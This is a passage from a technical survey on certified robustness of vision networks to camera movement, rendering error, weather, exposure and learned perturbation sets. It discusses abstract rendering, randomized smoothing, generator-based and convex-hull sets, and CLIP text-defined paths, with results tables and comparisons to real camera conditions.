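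Hu and colleagues reported about 80% certified accuracy with only 30% of the projected frames. This summary figure is given without a range of movement, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 81.7% for 10 cm. The method clearly needs fewer projections, but pixel noise tends to lower accuracy on clean images, as it did for TSS on ImageNet.

A variant of pixel-wise smoothing needs only the point cloud from a single frame, which a depth camera can record, instead of a map of the whole room. The cloud lacks any surfaces hidden from the camera's position, which leaves gaps in the images projected for other positions. These gaps are narrow for small movements, but if the camera moves far enough to see behind a cupboard, the cloud has no points to project there.

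Hu, Liu and Zhao proposed a deterministic alternative in their 2023 workshop paper, *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*. The method uses a dense point cloud to bound each pixel by linear functions of the camera's movement, then passes these bounds to an ordinary verifier. They argue that a safety-critical system should not depend on certificates that have a known chance of being false.

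### Rendering every image at once

A point cloud has gaps between its samples. Newer scene models fill the gaps and produce realistic pictures from any viewpoint. In 2025, Li, Ji and colleagues showed in *Abstract Rendering* how to compute bounds on all the pictures that such a model produces over a range of camera poses.

They started with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as hundreds of thousands of soft coloured blobs, called Gaussians. Each has a centre, a colour, an opacity, and a covariance matrix that sets its size, stretch and orientation. A training procedure fits these values to photographs. The program then computes the colour of a pixel in four steps.

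It first expresses every Gaussian in the camera's coordinates, subtracting the camera's position from the centre and turning both the centre and the covariance.

It then projects each Gaussian onto the image plane, which involves dividing by depth. Each Gaussian becomes an ellipse with centre m and 2x2 covariance matrix S.

The third step computes how strongly each Gaussian covers the pixel at position q. Its effective opacity is

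a = o × exp(−½ (q − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (q − m)),

where o is its own opacity. At the centre of the ellipse a equals o, and one standard deviation away it is about 0.61 × o.

In the last step, the program sorts the Gaussians by depth and blends their colours. Each contributes its colour times its effective opacity, times the fraction of light that the Gaussians in front of it let through. If a white Gaussian with a = 0.8 is in front of another white one with a = 0.5 on a black background, the pixel has the value 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

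The tool bounds all images at once by carrying linear bounds on each quantity through these steps, with the camera pose as the input. The turns, shifts, projections and exponentials need no special treatment, but the inverse S⁻¹ and the sorting needed new techniques.

### Inverting a matrix that varies

The textbook formula for the inverse of a 2x2 matrix divides its rearranged entries by the determinant. The entries and the determinant change together as the camera pose varies, but bounding them separately ignores this dependence. If the determinant can come close to zero, the resulting bounds on the quotient become very large.

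Li, Ji and colleagues instead expand the inverse around a fixed reference matrix from the middle of the range. The same trick works for ordinary numbers. If x lies between 0.8 and 1.2, let δ = 1 − x, and then

1/x = 1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + …

Stopping the series at the eighth power leaves an error of at most 0.2⁹/0.8, which is less than one millionth. The series contains only additions and multiplications, which linear bounds handle better than division. The error term still contains a division, but that term is tiny.

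In their 2x2 example, the textbook formula gave bounds with a total width of 1.22, compared with 0.70 for the series. Sampling the matrices gave a width of 0.66, so the series bounds were nearly tight. The series works only if the matrices in the range stay close enough to the reference. Otherwise the tool splits the range of poses.

Long, thin Gaussians still cause trouble because their covariance matrices are nearly singular. In one case, the entries of the covariance matrix varied by about 1%, but the top left entry of the inverse ranged from 38 to 52, which made the pixel bounds far too loose. Retraining the scene with a penalty on thin Gaussians tightened the bounds considerably, so the tightness of a certificate depends partly on how the scene model was built.

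### Which Gaussian is in front

Sorting causes a different kind of error. Suppose the depth of the Gaussian with a = 0.8 varies by one metre in either direction, and the one with a = 0.5 always lies exactly one metre behind it. Their depth ranges overlap, so a verifier that uses only the ranges cannot determine which comes first. It then allows each place in the sorted list to hold any opacity from 0.5 to 0.8. The resulting bounds on the pixel value are 0.6 and 1.2, although the true value is always 0.9 and no real pixel is brighter than 1.

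The tool avoids this by comparing the Gaussians in pairs instead of sorting them. The blended colour is

Σᵢ aᵢ × cᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ × front(j, i)),

where c is the colour and front(j, i) is 1 if Gaussian j is closer to the camera than Gaussian i, and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the same picture as sorting. But now the verifier looks at the difference between two depths, which in the example is always one metre, and gets exactly 0.9.

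In another example with three coloured Gaussians, the upper bound on a pixel's red value fell from 0.653 with sorting to 0.575 with pairs, while sampling reached 0.574. If two Gaussians change order within the range, the comparison can be either 0 or 1, and the bounds stay loose until the tool splits the range.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of Gaussians. The tool therefore divides the picture into small tiles and processes the Gaussians in batches. For one scene, larger batches cut the running time from 256 to 91 seconds but doubled memory use to about 21 gigabytes.

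The version of *Abstract Rendering* presented at NeurIPS 2025 (Ji, Li and colleagues) extended the method to neural radiance fields (NeRFs). A NeRF is a network that gives the colour and density at any point in space, and the renderer samples it along each pixel's line of sight. These samples always come in the same order, so the tool can blend them from back to front without sorting. It then uses each opacity only once, which keeps the bounds tight. In an example with five samples, this bounded the pixel value between 0.826 and 0.926, while the usual formula gave bounds of 0.780 and 1.029. Random tests produced values from 0.831 to 0.922.

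### Scale and tightness

The result is a pair of pictures, one with the lowest possible value of every pixel and one with the highest. Li, Ji and colleagues measure tightness by the average distance between a pixel's colours in the two pictures. This distance is 0 if the pixel is known exactly and the square root of 3, about 1.73, if it could be anything from black to white.

Their 2025 experiments included scenes with more than 750,000 Gaussians, but the ranges of camera movement were often tiny. In the table, "part" means one piece of the range of camera poses, and distances are in the scene's own units.

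| Scene | Gaussians | Camera range | Parts | Average gap, proven | Average gap, sampled | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | 113,368 | shift of 10 | 100 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 48 minutes |
| Pine trees | 113,368 | shift of 10 | 200 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 82 minutes |
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | turn of 0.1 radians | 10 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 22 minutes |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | shift of 0.002 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 10 minutes |
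| Airport | 878,217 | turn of 0.001 radians | 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 minutes |

For the airport, a turn of 0.001 radians (0.06 degrees) hardly changes the sampled pictures, but the proven gap is 20 times as wide as the sampled one. Sampling can miss extreme images, so the true gap lies between the two, though most of the proven gap is probably error from the bounds. In the NeurIPS paper, Ji and colleagues describe the excess as at most 3%. That is hard to reconcile with their table, where the average gap for a toy bulldozer was again 0.51, against 0.22 from sampling.

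An earlier method by Habeeb and colleagues (2024) bounds images of scenes made of triangles, but only for camera shifts. Abstract rendering was about twice as fast as this method on one scene and 14 times as fast on another. For larger shifts, abstract rendering had a wider average gap, up to 0.32 compared with 0.14, though the time saved can be used to split the range into smaller parts.

### Certified classifiers and pose estimators

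The March 2025 preprint only computed bounds on the images' pixel values. In the conference version, Ji and colleagues passed those bounds to CROWN, a linear-relaxation verifier, and certified networks for three tasks.

In the classification test, a camera circles an aeroplane, a car or a truck at a fixed distance and height while a CIFAR-10 network classifies the object. The tool divided the full circle into 62,832 pieces of less than 0.006 degrees each for the Gaussian scenes, and into 3,142 pieces for the NeRFs. In the pose estimation test, the camera moves along a straight line while a network estimates its position relative to the object. A piece counts as certified if the error stays within 20% everywhere in it.

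| Task and object (2025) | Scene model | Camera range | Correct in samples | Certified | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, aeroplane | Gaussians | full circle | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19.0 |
| Classifier, car | Gaussians | full circle | 96.3% | 76.7% | 14.7 |
| Classifier, truck | Gaussians | full circle | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16.1 |
| Classifier, aeroplane | NeRF | full circle | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 |
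| Classifier, car | NeRF | full circle | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2.0 |
| Pose, aeroplane | Gaussians | 6 metres | 52.4% | 23.3% | 6.0 |
| Pose, truck | Gaussians | 1 metre | 37.6% | 22.2% | 5.2 |
| Pose, aeroplane | NeRF | 20 metres | 46.7% | 37.2% | 1.4 |
| Pose, truck | NeRF | 2 metres | 75.1% | 70.0% | 0.9 |

The percentages are shares of camera positions around one object, not of test images. A figure of 74.5% means the network provably recognizes this aeroplane from about three quarters of the circle. This guarantee does not cover another aeroplane, a different background or a camera slightly higher up.

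Side views of the aeroplane and the car were the easiest to certify, as was the front left of the truck, probably because these views show more of the object or its typical features. An engineer could use a map of the certified directions to decide from which side a drone should approach.

The difference between the last two percentages in each row is the share of pieces that remain undecided. For the truck in the Gaussian scene, 40% of the pieces passed every sampled test but had no proof. One cause, according to Ji and colleagues, is that the tool bounds each pixel separately and so loses the relationship between neighbouring pixels. Using narrow pieces compensates for this, but at about one second per piece, one circle takes most of a day. Letting the camera's height vary as well would multiply the number of pieces again.

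For object detection, the tool certified between 42.4% and 80.4% of the pieces, depending on the object and the scene model. A piece counted as certified if the detector always returned a box above a chosen confidence threshold. The threshold was about 0.45 for the Gaussian scenes and 0.12 for the NeRFs, so the higher NeRF results come from an easier test. Ji and colleagues leave certifying visual control to future work, while *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) bounds the actions of a robot policy under changed camera views.

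### When the scene model is wrong

Each certificate applies to the images its scene model produces. The methods differ in how much information they require and which errors they don't cover.

| Method | Needed besides the network | Guarantee | Typical error in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-scene bounds | camera data and, for shifts, the position of the surface | deterministic | objects that stand out from the surface |
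| Camera motion smoothing | dense point cloud and camera data | high confidence, for the vote | missing or misplaced points |
| Pixel-wise smoothing | point cloud, possibly from one frame | high confidence, for the vote | surfaces hidden from the recorded view |
| Abstract rendering | complete scene model trained on photographs | deterministic | difference between rendered and real pictures |

The flat-surface assumption can fail in a road scene. Suppose a camera is 1.5 metres above the road and 5 metres from a bollard that is 1 metre high. The top of the bollard appears in the same pixel row as a point on the road 15 metres away. If the camera moves sideways, the top of the bollard moves three times as far in the picture as the formula for the road predicts. The certificate then covers pictures with the bollard in the wrong place, and the real picture may lie outside the enclosure.

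Video stabilization has the same problem. *CamFlow+* (2026) aligns neighbouring video frames by estimating the camera's motion. In scenes with parallax, methods that use a single homography left more visible misalignment than CamFlow+ did. The comparison did not test classifiers, but it shows that such errors are visible in ordinary footage.

An error in the assumed distance is easier to deal with. For a flat sign that faces the camera, the picture shifts by the camera's sideways movement divided by the distance. If an engineer assumes 12 metres and certifies sideways movements of up to 1.2 metres, but the sign is only 10 metres away, the certificate covers movements of only up to 1 metre. Durand and colleagues include the camera's starting position among their parameters, so a verifier could cover the whole range of possible distances. This would give the verifier more parameters to split,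 and their experiments varied only one parameter at a time.

Abstract rendering can also treat some properties of the scene as uncertain. Li, Ji and colleagues let the trees in one scene move by up to a metre, change colour or become more transparent, and the pixel bounds contained all the sampled pictures. This helps when someone knows which properties may vary and by how much, but it does not cover objects missing from the scene model.

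The proof also does not cover general inaccuracy in the rendered pictures, meaning how far they differ from real photographs, which was often larger than the changes under study. Ji and colleagues report the quality of their Gaussian scenes as a signal-to-noise ratio, which converts to a typical error of about 0.04 for the aeroplane and 0.11 for the airport, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. By comparison, the rendered picture hardly changes while the camera moves through one of the 62,832 pieces of its circle around the aeroplane. Covering a real camera would require pixel bounds wide enough to include the rendering error, and at 0.04 per pixel many of the certificates would probably fail.

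## Weather and other changes without a formula

Snow has no one-line formula like the one for uniform haze. A program can draw snowflakes on a photograph, but each flake has its own position, size and brightness, so a hundred flakes need several hundred parameters. The result still lacks the white ground and dull light of a real snowy scene. Dusk and dirt on a lens also lack a simple formula, because the brightness of each surface at dusk depends on which lamps reach it, and dirt can have any shape.

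Without a formula T(x, κ), a verifier has no transformation set to work on, so researchers have built the set from examples, either by training a network to generate the changed images or by mixing a handful of example images. A newer approach is to describe the change in words and use a model that relates text to images.

### Learning the set from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, trained a generator on pairs of images, such as a clear photograph and the same photograph with fog. The generator g takes the clear photograph x and a list of numbers z, called the latent code, and returns a changed image. The learned perturbation set is

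S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

The code replaces the transformation parameters, and a ball of radius ε replaces the parameter range.

The generator is the decoder of a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks trained together. The encoder receives a clear photograph and its foggy counterpart and returns a normal distribution over codes. The prior network receives only the clear photograph and also returns a distribution over codes. During training, the decoder receives the clear photograph and a code drawn from the encoder's distribution, and learns to reproduce the foggy image.

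The training loss is the reproduction error plus a penalty on the difference between the two distributions. The penalty keeps the codes for fog near the centre of the prior network's distribution, so a ball around that centre can contain them. Distances in the ball are in units of the prior's standard deviation.

To choose the radius, Wong and Kolter computed the codes of pairs held out of training and took the largest distance from the centre. They prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, because a small set leaves out real changes.

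### Measuring the fit

A certificate for the learned set is useful only if real changes fall inside it. To test this, Wong and Kolter take a new pair and search the ball for the code that produces the image closest to the real changed image. The remaining distance is the approximation error. They also measure the average error over random codes, which matters more for data augmentation than for certificates.

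Successful training provably keeps both errors small, although the bound on the average error is larger by an exponential factor. Training does not limit how strange the strangest image in the set can be, because the error can be small on average and still be very large at a few codes.

The main experiment used a collection of CIFAR-10 images that software had altered in standard ways. Wong and Kolter left out the three kinds of pixel noise and kept twelve corruptions at their highest strength: four blurs, snow, frost, fog, and five digital changes such as low contrast and JPEG compression. They chose a radius of 28.

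On test images, the approximation had a mean squared error of about 0.005 per pixel value, or a typical error of 0.07 for pixel values between 0 and 1. By the same squared measure, random codes gave 0.029, and the most distant image that an attack found in the set gave 0.17.

Learning a set may not take many changed versions of each image. In a test on rotated, rescaled and shifted digits, using one changed version per digit gave as low an approximation error as using an unlimited number.

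### Certified corruptions and lighting

Wong and Kolter certify a classifier on the learned set by applying randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise to the latent code instead of the pixels. The usual radius σΦ⁻¹(p) then holds in the latent space. The table gives their 2020 results for CIFAR-10 at three radii, within which a quarter, half and three quarters of the codes of corrupted images fall.

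| σ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the twelve corruptions | Certified, radius 2.7 | Certified, radius 3.9 | Certified, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

The certified accuracy in the last row, 86.7%, equals the clean accuracy. That would require the correct class to receive at least 80% of the vote for every correctly classified image, so the entry may be a copying error.

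No certified accuracy in the table covers the full range of weather. The codes of different corruptions lie at different distances from the centre, and a ball of radius 5 contains all the codes for defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out snow, frost and fog. The certified accuracy of 39.4% at radius 3.9 is therefore a result about blur and compression.

Attacks suggest that a network can be robust at larger radii. Wong and Kolter trained one network on the worst codes they could find, and it was 55.6% accurate when they attacked it at radius 10.2. Under the same attack, a network trained directly on the corrupted images was 17.8% accurate, and an ordinary one was 10.1% accurate.

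The smoothing certificate, like the rotation certificates of Alfarra and colleagues, assumes that the original photograph is available, but in use the camera delivers a picture that is already foggy. Passing that picture through the generator changes it a second time, and the result may not equal that of passing the original through once with the sum of the two codes.

For lighting, Wong and Kolter used about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The network labeled every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. None of the lighting conditions was treated as the original, so they trained the generator on random pairs from the same scene. The approximation error on new scenes was 0.006.

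A network trained under one fixed light labelled 37.2% of the test pixels correctly, but only 14.9% under the worst lighting an attack found in the full set. Training on the worst lighting codes raised these figures to 41.7% and 35.4%. A smoothed network reached 30.7% on ordinary lighting changes and had a certified accuracy of 12.4% at a radius containing half of those changes. Near the edge of the full set, the generator produces shadows dark enough to hide objects, so a person would make some of the same errors there.

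### Verifying a line through a generator

Deterministic verification of a generator is harder, because bounds have to propagate through the generator and then the classifier. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) made this feasible in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* by restricting the codes to a straight line.

One method encodes a photograph of a face and its mirror image as two codes. From the points along the line between these codes, a generator produces images of a head that gradually turns from one side to the other. The task is to prove that a second network, which detects 40 attributes such as "bald" or "young", gives the same answer along the whole line.

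Linear relaxation fails here, as it does for wide rotations, because its enclosure includes the average of the two end images. In this case, the average shows two half-transparent faces looking in opposite directions. Mirman and colleagues tried such relaxations and proved nothing with them.

A ReLU network turns a straight line segment into a chain of straight segments, with a new corner wherever a neuron's input crosses zero. Following every segment gives exact answers, but the number of segments can grow exponentially with depth, and the program often runs out of memory. The tool ApproxLine therefore replaces groups of short segments with boxes, which it bounds with interval arithmetic, and follows the remaining segments exactly.

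In a small example from the paper, the chain has four segments, which make up 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% of the line. A layer of ReLUs splits two of them, making six. ApproxLine encloses the five short ones in a single box and keeps the long one as a segment. The classifier is right everywhere in the box but not everywhere on the long segment, so it is provably right on at least 60% of the line.

In 2020, Mirman and colleagues applied the tool to a generator with 74,128 neurons and a detector with 24,676, using 64x64-pixel face images. On 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, the lower and upper bounds on the share of consistent answers differed by less than 0.002 on average. Each pair took under 30 seconds. For the turning head, they proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed correct along the entire line.

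They also moved a face along a line that adds a moustache. The detector's outputs for 30 attributes provably did not change along the line, but its output for "no beard" was correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of it.

These shares are computed as if all positions on the line were equally likely. Equal steps in the code may not turn the head by equal angles, so 83.5% is not the probability of a correct answer for a real person.

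A single line in the latent space also covers little variation. It contains one way for a head to turn, with no changes in lighting or expression except those the generator happens to add. For a line to represent one kind of change, *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) requires that each change in meaning correspond to a single direction in the latent space and that the images change continuously along it. The paper notes that generative models rarely meet both conditions without further work.

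### Mixing example images

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, object that a generator can bias the result and gives users little control over the changes. They start from a photograph X₀ and examples X₁ to Xₙ of the same scene under changed conditions. The examples can come from a simulator, an image editor or a generator. The transformation set is their convex hull, which contains every weighted average

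α₀X₀ + α₁X₁ + … + αₙXₙ,

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. With four examples, the verifier has only four free parameters, and an engineer can look at every example.

Luo and colleagues propose the hull for brightness, contrast, weather, motion blur and dust on the lens. It fits better when the change follows a straight line between images. Brightness and contrast changes do, except where pixels reach black or white. Uniform haze and a smudge that stays in place as it becomes more opaque also follow a straight line.

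The convex hull of two pictures of falling snow contains blends in which the flakes from each picture fade in or out, but no picture with solid flakes in new places. A certificate for the hull therefore gives little assurance about a picture taken a second later in the same snowfall.

Luo and colleagues exclude viewpoint changes and object movement for a similar reason. The average of two views of an aeroplane shows two faint aeroplanes instead of one in an intermediate position.

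Luo and colleagues apply their method to estimating the position and orientation of a parked airliner. A network finds 23 keypoints on the aircraft, such as points on its wings, and a geometric procedure computes the pose from them. The engineer states how far the pose may be off, and a linear approximation converts this limit into a permitted error for each keypoint. For each keypoint, the network outputs a map that peaks at the likely position. They divide the map into cells of the permitted size and treat each cell as a class, which turns the task into a classification problem for an existing verifier.

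The table gives the 2024 results for a small convolutional network with 64x64-pixel inputs. The percentages are out of the images for which the network already estimated an acceptable pose from the unchanged photograph. The wider tolerance also allows 1.5 times the position error.

| Change | Verified, tolerance 10 degrees | Verified, tolerance 15 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle or person beside the aircraft, 2 examples | 55.0% | 88.5% |
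| Vehicle or person beside the aircraft, 4 examples | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| Vehicle or person covering part of the aircraft, 2 examples | 42.2% | 74.1% |
| Vehicle or person covering part of the aircraft, 4 examples | 28.0% | 50.4% |
| Brightness, up to 2 of 255 levels | 56.0% | 88.5% |
| Contrast, up to 1% | 56.0% | 87.4% |

For a much larger network, ResNet-18 with 256x256-pixel inputs, about 94% of the images were verified against small random squares. Verification took 5 minutes per image when the squares lay beside the aircraft and 26 minutes when they covered keypoints.

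The experiments did not include weather, blur or dirt. The brightness range is only two levels out of 255, less than 1% of the scale. Most images in the hulls with vehicles show half-transparent vehicles in the places where the examples had them. The certificate does not cover a solid vehicle anywhere else.

The step from keypoints to pose is not fully sound either, because it relies on a linear approximation. Luo and colleagues checked it on 15 million sets of keypoints with errors at the permitted limits. With the wider limits, 99.66% of the sets gave an acceptable pose. Tightening the limits by a third raised this to 99.99% but lowered the verified share in the first row of the table from 88.5% to 55.6%.

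### Directions defined by text

A vision-language model such as CLIP (OpenAI, 2021) converts images and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings, each a vector of length 1. It classifies a photograph by finding the sentence, such as "a photo of a gyoza", whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) use this structure to certify robustness to changes that a user describes in words. They are not the group that developed CGT.

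The user supplies two sentences that differ only in the property of interest, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The embeddings of the two sentences span a plane. The method splits the photograph's embedding into a part within this plane, of length r, and a remainder z⊥ at right angles to it. It then rotates the first part and keeps the remainder fixed:

γ(φ) = r(cos φ × e₁ + sin φ × e₂) + z⊥,

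where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane. The angle φ measures how strongly the new property is present. The path ends at the angle of the second sentence or of a reference image that shows the property.

The similarity to each class is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, so the margin between two classes along the path has the form

m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C.

The prediction can change only where the margin between two classes is zero, and this equation can be solved exactly. Solving it for every pair of classes and sorting the solutions divides the path into intervals where the prediction is constant. This method runs the model only once on the photograph and doesn't compute bounds for any layer.

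If A = 0.06, B = −0.08 and C = 0.02, the margin starts at 0.08 and reaches zero at 48.4 degrees, so the prediction holds up to that angle unless another class overtakes it first. In an example from the paper, a photograph of gyoza keeps its label for the first 77% of the path towards "triangular" and is then classified as a samosa.

The result is exact for the path, but the embeddings on the path may not correspond to any photograph. Yang and colleagues therefore add a misalignment budget δ and assume that the embedding of the real changed image lies within a distance δ of the path. This deviation can change the margin by at most δ times the distance between the embeddings of the two class sentences. If that distance is 0.4 and δ is 0.1, the margin must stay above 0.04, and the certified interval in the example shrinks from 48.4 to 25.3 degrees.

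The user chooses δ because Yang and colleagues did not measure how misaligned real images are. One of their illustrations gives a rough idea of the size. The photographs closest to the end of the "triangular" path had a similarity of about 0.92, which means a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.92) = 0.4. These photographs show other food, so the same gyoza in a new shape might lie closer. But if δ were 0.4, the margin in the example would have to exceed 0.16, and the method could not certify even the starting point.

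Yang and colleagues also drew random embeddings within δ of the path. Inside the certified intervals, the prediction almost always matched the certified one, as the proof requires. It usually stayed the same outside them too. The certified share of the path fell as δ grew. The bound is therefore conservative compared with random sampling, though random draws seldom hit the worst direction. This test checks the mathematics for a given δ, but not whether real images stay within δ of the path.

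In a second test, Yang and colleagues compared the paths with sequences of real images. For each sequence, they fitted a curve to the embeddings and measured the share of the curve on which the prediction stayed constant. The table gives the average difference between this share and the certified share, in percentage points. The baseline, ExactLine, certifies linear blends of the first and last images.

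| Change and dataset (2026) | ExactLine | Path ending at a sentence | Path ending at a reference image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumination, food | 7.4 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Illumination, human actions | 7.9 | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| Viewpoint, cars | 31.7 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Colour, textures | 29.9 | 21.3 | 19.3 |
| Viewpoint, aircraft | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |

The text-defined paths usually came closer than the mixed images, but for aircraft they were still off by more than a quarter of the path. The comparison is also partly circular, because the certified model helped put the real images in order. Some other entries in the paper are zero, but Yang and colleagues note that this can happen just because the prediction never changes along the sequence. None of the comparisons involved weather.

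### When the real change lies outside the set

A proof over a learned set can be correct and still not cover the snowfall that a camera records. The generator may never produce that kind of snow, the hull may include flakes only in the wrong places, and the text-defined path may lie too far from the real embedding. The same limitation applies to the surrogate networks used in smoothing and to generators that stand in for a camera in a control loop.

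Robustness to known corruptions may carry over poorly to unfamiliar ones. Wong and Kolter tested their classifiers on three corruptions that the generator had not been trained on: Gaussian blur, spatter and stronger colours. The smoothed classifier with the most noise was 84.7% accurate on the twelve known corruptions but 65.0% on the new ones, where an ordinary network reached 68.1%.

The set can also include images it shouldn't, so if a proof fails on a generated image, the generator may be at fault. Mirman and colleagues therefore describe their method as checking whether the generator and detector agree, which tests the detector only if the user trusts the generator.

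One remedy is to test coverage on new image pairs and report the worst case as well as the average. Suppose that for each of 1,000 random pairs, the learned set contains an image within a distance δ of the changed photograph. Then, with 99.9% confidence, the same is true of at least 99.3% of all pairs from that source. The guarantee for a new photograph is therefore statistical, even if the proof over the set is deterministic.

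Even if every real image is within δ of a certified one, the network could still fail on the real image. The certificate therefore needs an error margin, so that the network is provably right within δ of every image in the set. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, an average squared error of 0.005 over 3,072 pixel values corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 3.9. Cohen and colleagues could certify few ImageNet images even at radius 3.0. Reducing the margin to 0.5 would require the generator's squared error to be about 60 times smaller.

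With a generator or a hull, an engineer can also look at the image on which a proof failed and decide whether a camera could have taken it. An embedding provides no such image, and the nearest photographs in a dataset are a poor substitute. Yang and colleagues advise against treating their certificates as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or for safety-critical use.

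## How the modelled changes compare with real cameras and weather

A real change to a camera's picture can fall outside a certified set because it is too large for the parameter range or because no parameter value can reproduce it. Widening the range helps only in the first case.

### Exposure, gamma and glare

A sensor measures light, but an ordinary image file stores a compressed version of it. A common approximation is

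stored value = light^(1/2.2),

with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Doubling the exposure (one stop, in photographers' terms) doubles the light, so it multiplies every stored value by 2^(1/2.2), or 1.37. Exposure is therefore a change of contrast in the sense of the certificates, where contrast multiplies pixel values, and not a brightness shift.

By this approximation, the contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4 that Li and colleagues certified on ImageNet correspond to 1.6 stops of underexposure and 1.1 stops of overexposure. One stop of overexposure turns every stored value above 0.73 white, and their certificate leaves out this clipping. No formula of this kind can restore detail missing from the original photograph. If the sky is already pure white, reducing the exposure by one stop in software turns it a uniform grey of 0.73, while a real camera at the lower setting might record clouds.

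Scattered light inside a lens adds the same amount of light across the whole picture, whereas a brightness shift adds the same amount to every stored pixel value. Scattered light equal to 1% of the sensor's full scale raises the stored value of a black pixel from 0 to 0.12, but that of a mid-grey pixel only from 0.50 to 0.51. A uniform shift therefore describes a slider in image software better than it describes glare. Lens flare also adds bright spots and streaks. In a sketch of the space of possible image changes, Durand and colleagues place flare and snow farther from the original photograph than the camera movements they model.

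Korzh and colleagues certified gamma correction with exponents between 1 and 2. If a program mistakenly passes light values without gamma compression to a network trained on ordinary image files, the effect is the same as applying an exponent of 2.2, just outside that range. Smoothing could cover exposure and gamma together, but it would still leave out the clipping.

Automatic exposure is harder to model because it depends on the scene. When a white lorry fills half the frame, the camera darkens everything else. That darkening may lie within the certified range, but the certificate covers only changes to the original photograph, which contains no lorry. The adjustment also takes time. If the road outside a tunnel is 16 times as bright as the road inside, the stored values in the first frames after the exit are 3.5 times too high, and everything that would be above 0.28 at the correct exposure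 turns white.

A shadow darkens one part of the picture and leaves the rest unchanged, so a uniform change of contrast can't reproduce it. A verifier could treat the position of the shadow's edge as a parameter and bound how each pixel's value changes with it, as it does for rotation. The lighting set that Wong and Kolter learned from photographs includes shadows, but certified accuracy on it was low.

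Size matters too, since nobody can be sure of the range in advance. Li and colleagues tested what happens to their ImageNet certificates when the range turns out wider than planned:

| Change (2021) | Planned range | Certified | Wider range | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 40% | 70.0% | 50% | 69.6% |
| Contrast, with brightness up to 40% | 40% | 61.4% | 50% | 45.0% |
| Gaussian blur, variance | 36 | 51.6% | 44 | 48.8% |
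| Translation, pixels | 100 | 50.0% | 110 | 46.8% |
| Rotation, with brightness up to 20% | 30 degrees | 26.8% | 45 degrees | 21.8% |

Most certificates degrade slowly as the range of changes widens. The certificate for contrast, the parameter closest to exposure, degrades the most, although the wider range adds only 0.2 stops of overexposure and 0.6 stops of underexposure.

### How far a camera mount moves

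*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* lists leftover calibration errors, shifting mounts and heat as causes of camera drift on robots. Its 2026 experiments let a fixed camera rotate by up to 1 degree about each axis and move by up to 1 mm along each axis. These limits are assumed rather than measured from real drift. The guarantee is probabilistic and applies to camera poses drawn uniformly from within these limits.

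Simple geometry gives a rough idea of whether 1 degree is enough. An aluminium bracket 10 cm long and 2 cm thick bends by about 0.07 degrees if one side is 10 °C warmer than the other. Refitting a camera can leave it about half a degree off if its two screws sit 4 cm apart and each has 0.2 mm of play in either direction. A braking car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres pitches by 1.3 degrees when its nose sinks 3 cm and its tail rises 3 cm, which changes the camera's angle to the road even though the mount has not moved.

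For a camera with a 60-degree field of view and a network input 224 pixels wide, a yaw of 1 degree moves the middle of the image by 3.4 pixels and the edges by 4.5. Moving the camera sideways by 1 mm shifts an object half a metre away by 0.4 pixels. Small errors in angle therefore matter much more than small errors in position, except for very close objects.

The certified ranges for smoothing are large compared with these numbers, but they apply to image rotations (up to 30 degrees on ImageNet) and translations (up to 100 pixels). Image rotation corresponds only to roll, and translation moves the whole picture by the same distance, whereas yaw and pitch can move the edges farther than the middle. The homographies of Durand and colleagues have the right form for yaw and pitch, but their certificates cover at most a few degrees, and only about 1 degree for the runway classifier. These certificates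 also cover a single parameter, while a loose mount turns about several axes at once.

Their method assumes that the engineer knows the lens distortion and has corrected it. An error in that correction shifts pixels by amounts that vary smoothly across the picture, and the resulting distortion is neither a rotation nor a homography. The smooth pixel displacements that Ruoss and colleagues certified model this error better. They certified displacements of 0.4 pixels on MNIST, which could match both the form and the size of calibration errors below that limit, though so far only on small images.

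Vibration also distorts images from cameras that read out their rows one after another. If the readout takes 20 milliseconds and the mount vibrates 25 times a second, the camera goes through half a vibration cycle between the top row and the bottom row, so straight posts look bent in the image.

### Blur that depends on distance and speed

The certificates for blur model it as one kernel applied to the whole picture. This suits a quick turn of the camera, which smears near and distant objects almost equally, but it is a poor model of blur from a moving vehicle, which smears near objects more. For example, if a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels points out of the side of a car at 36 km/h, the car moves 5 cm during a 5-millisecond exposure. That smears a post 5 metres away over 10 pixels and a house 50 metres away over 1 pixel. When the camera points forwards, the blur is zero in the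 direction of travel and grows towards the edges of the picture.

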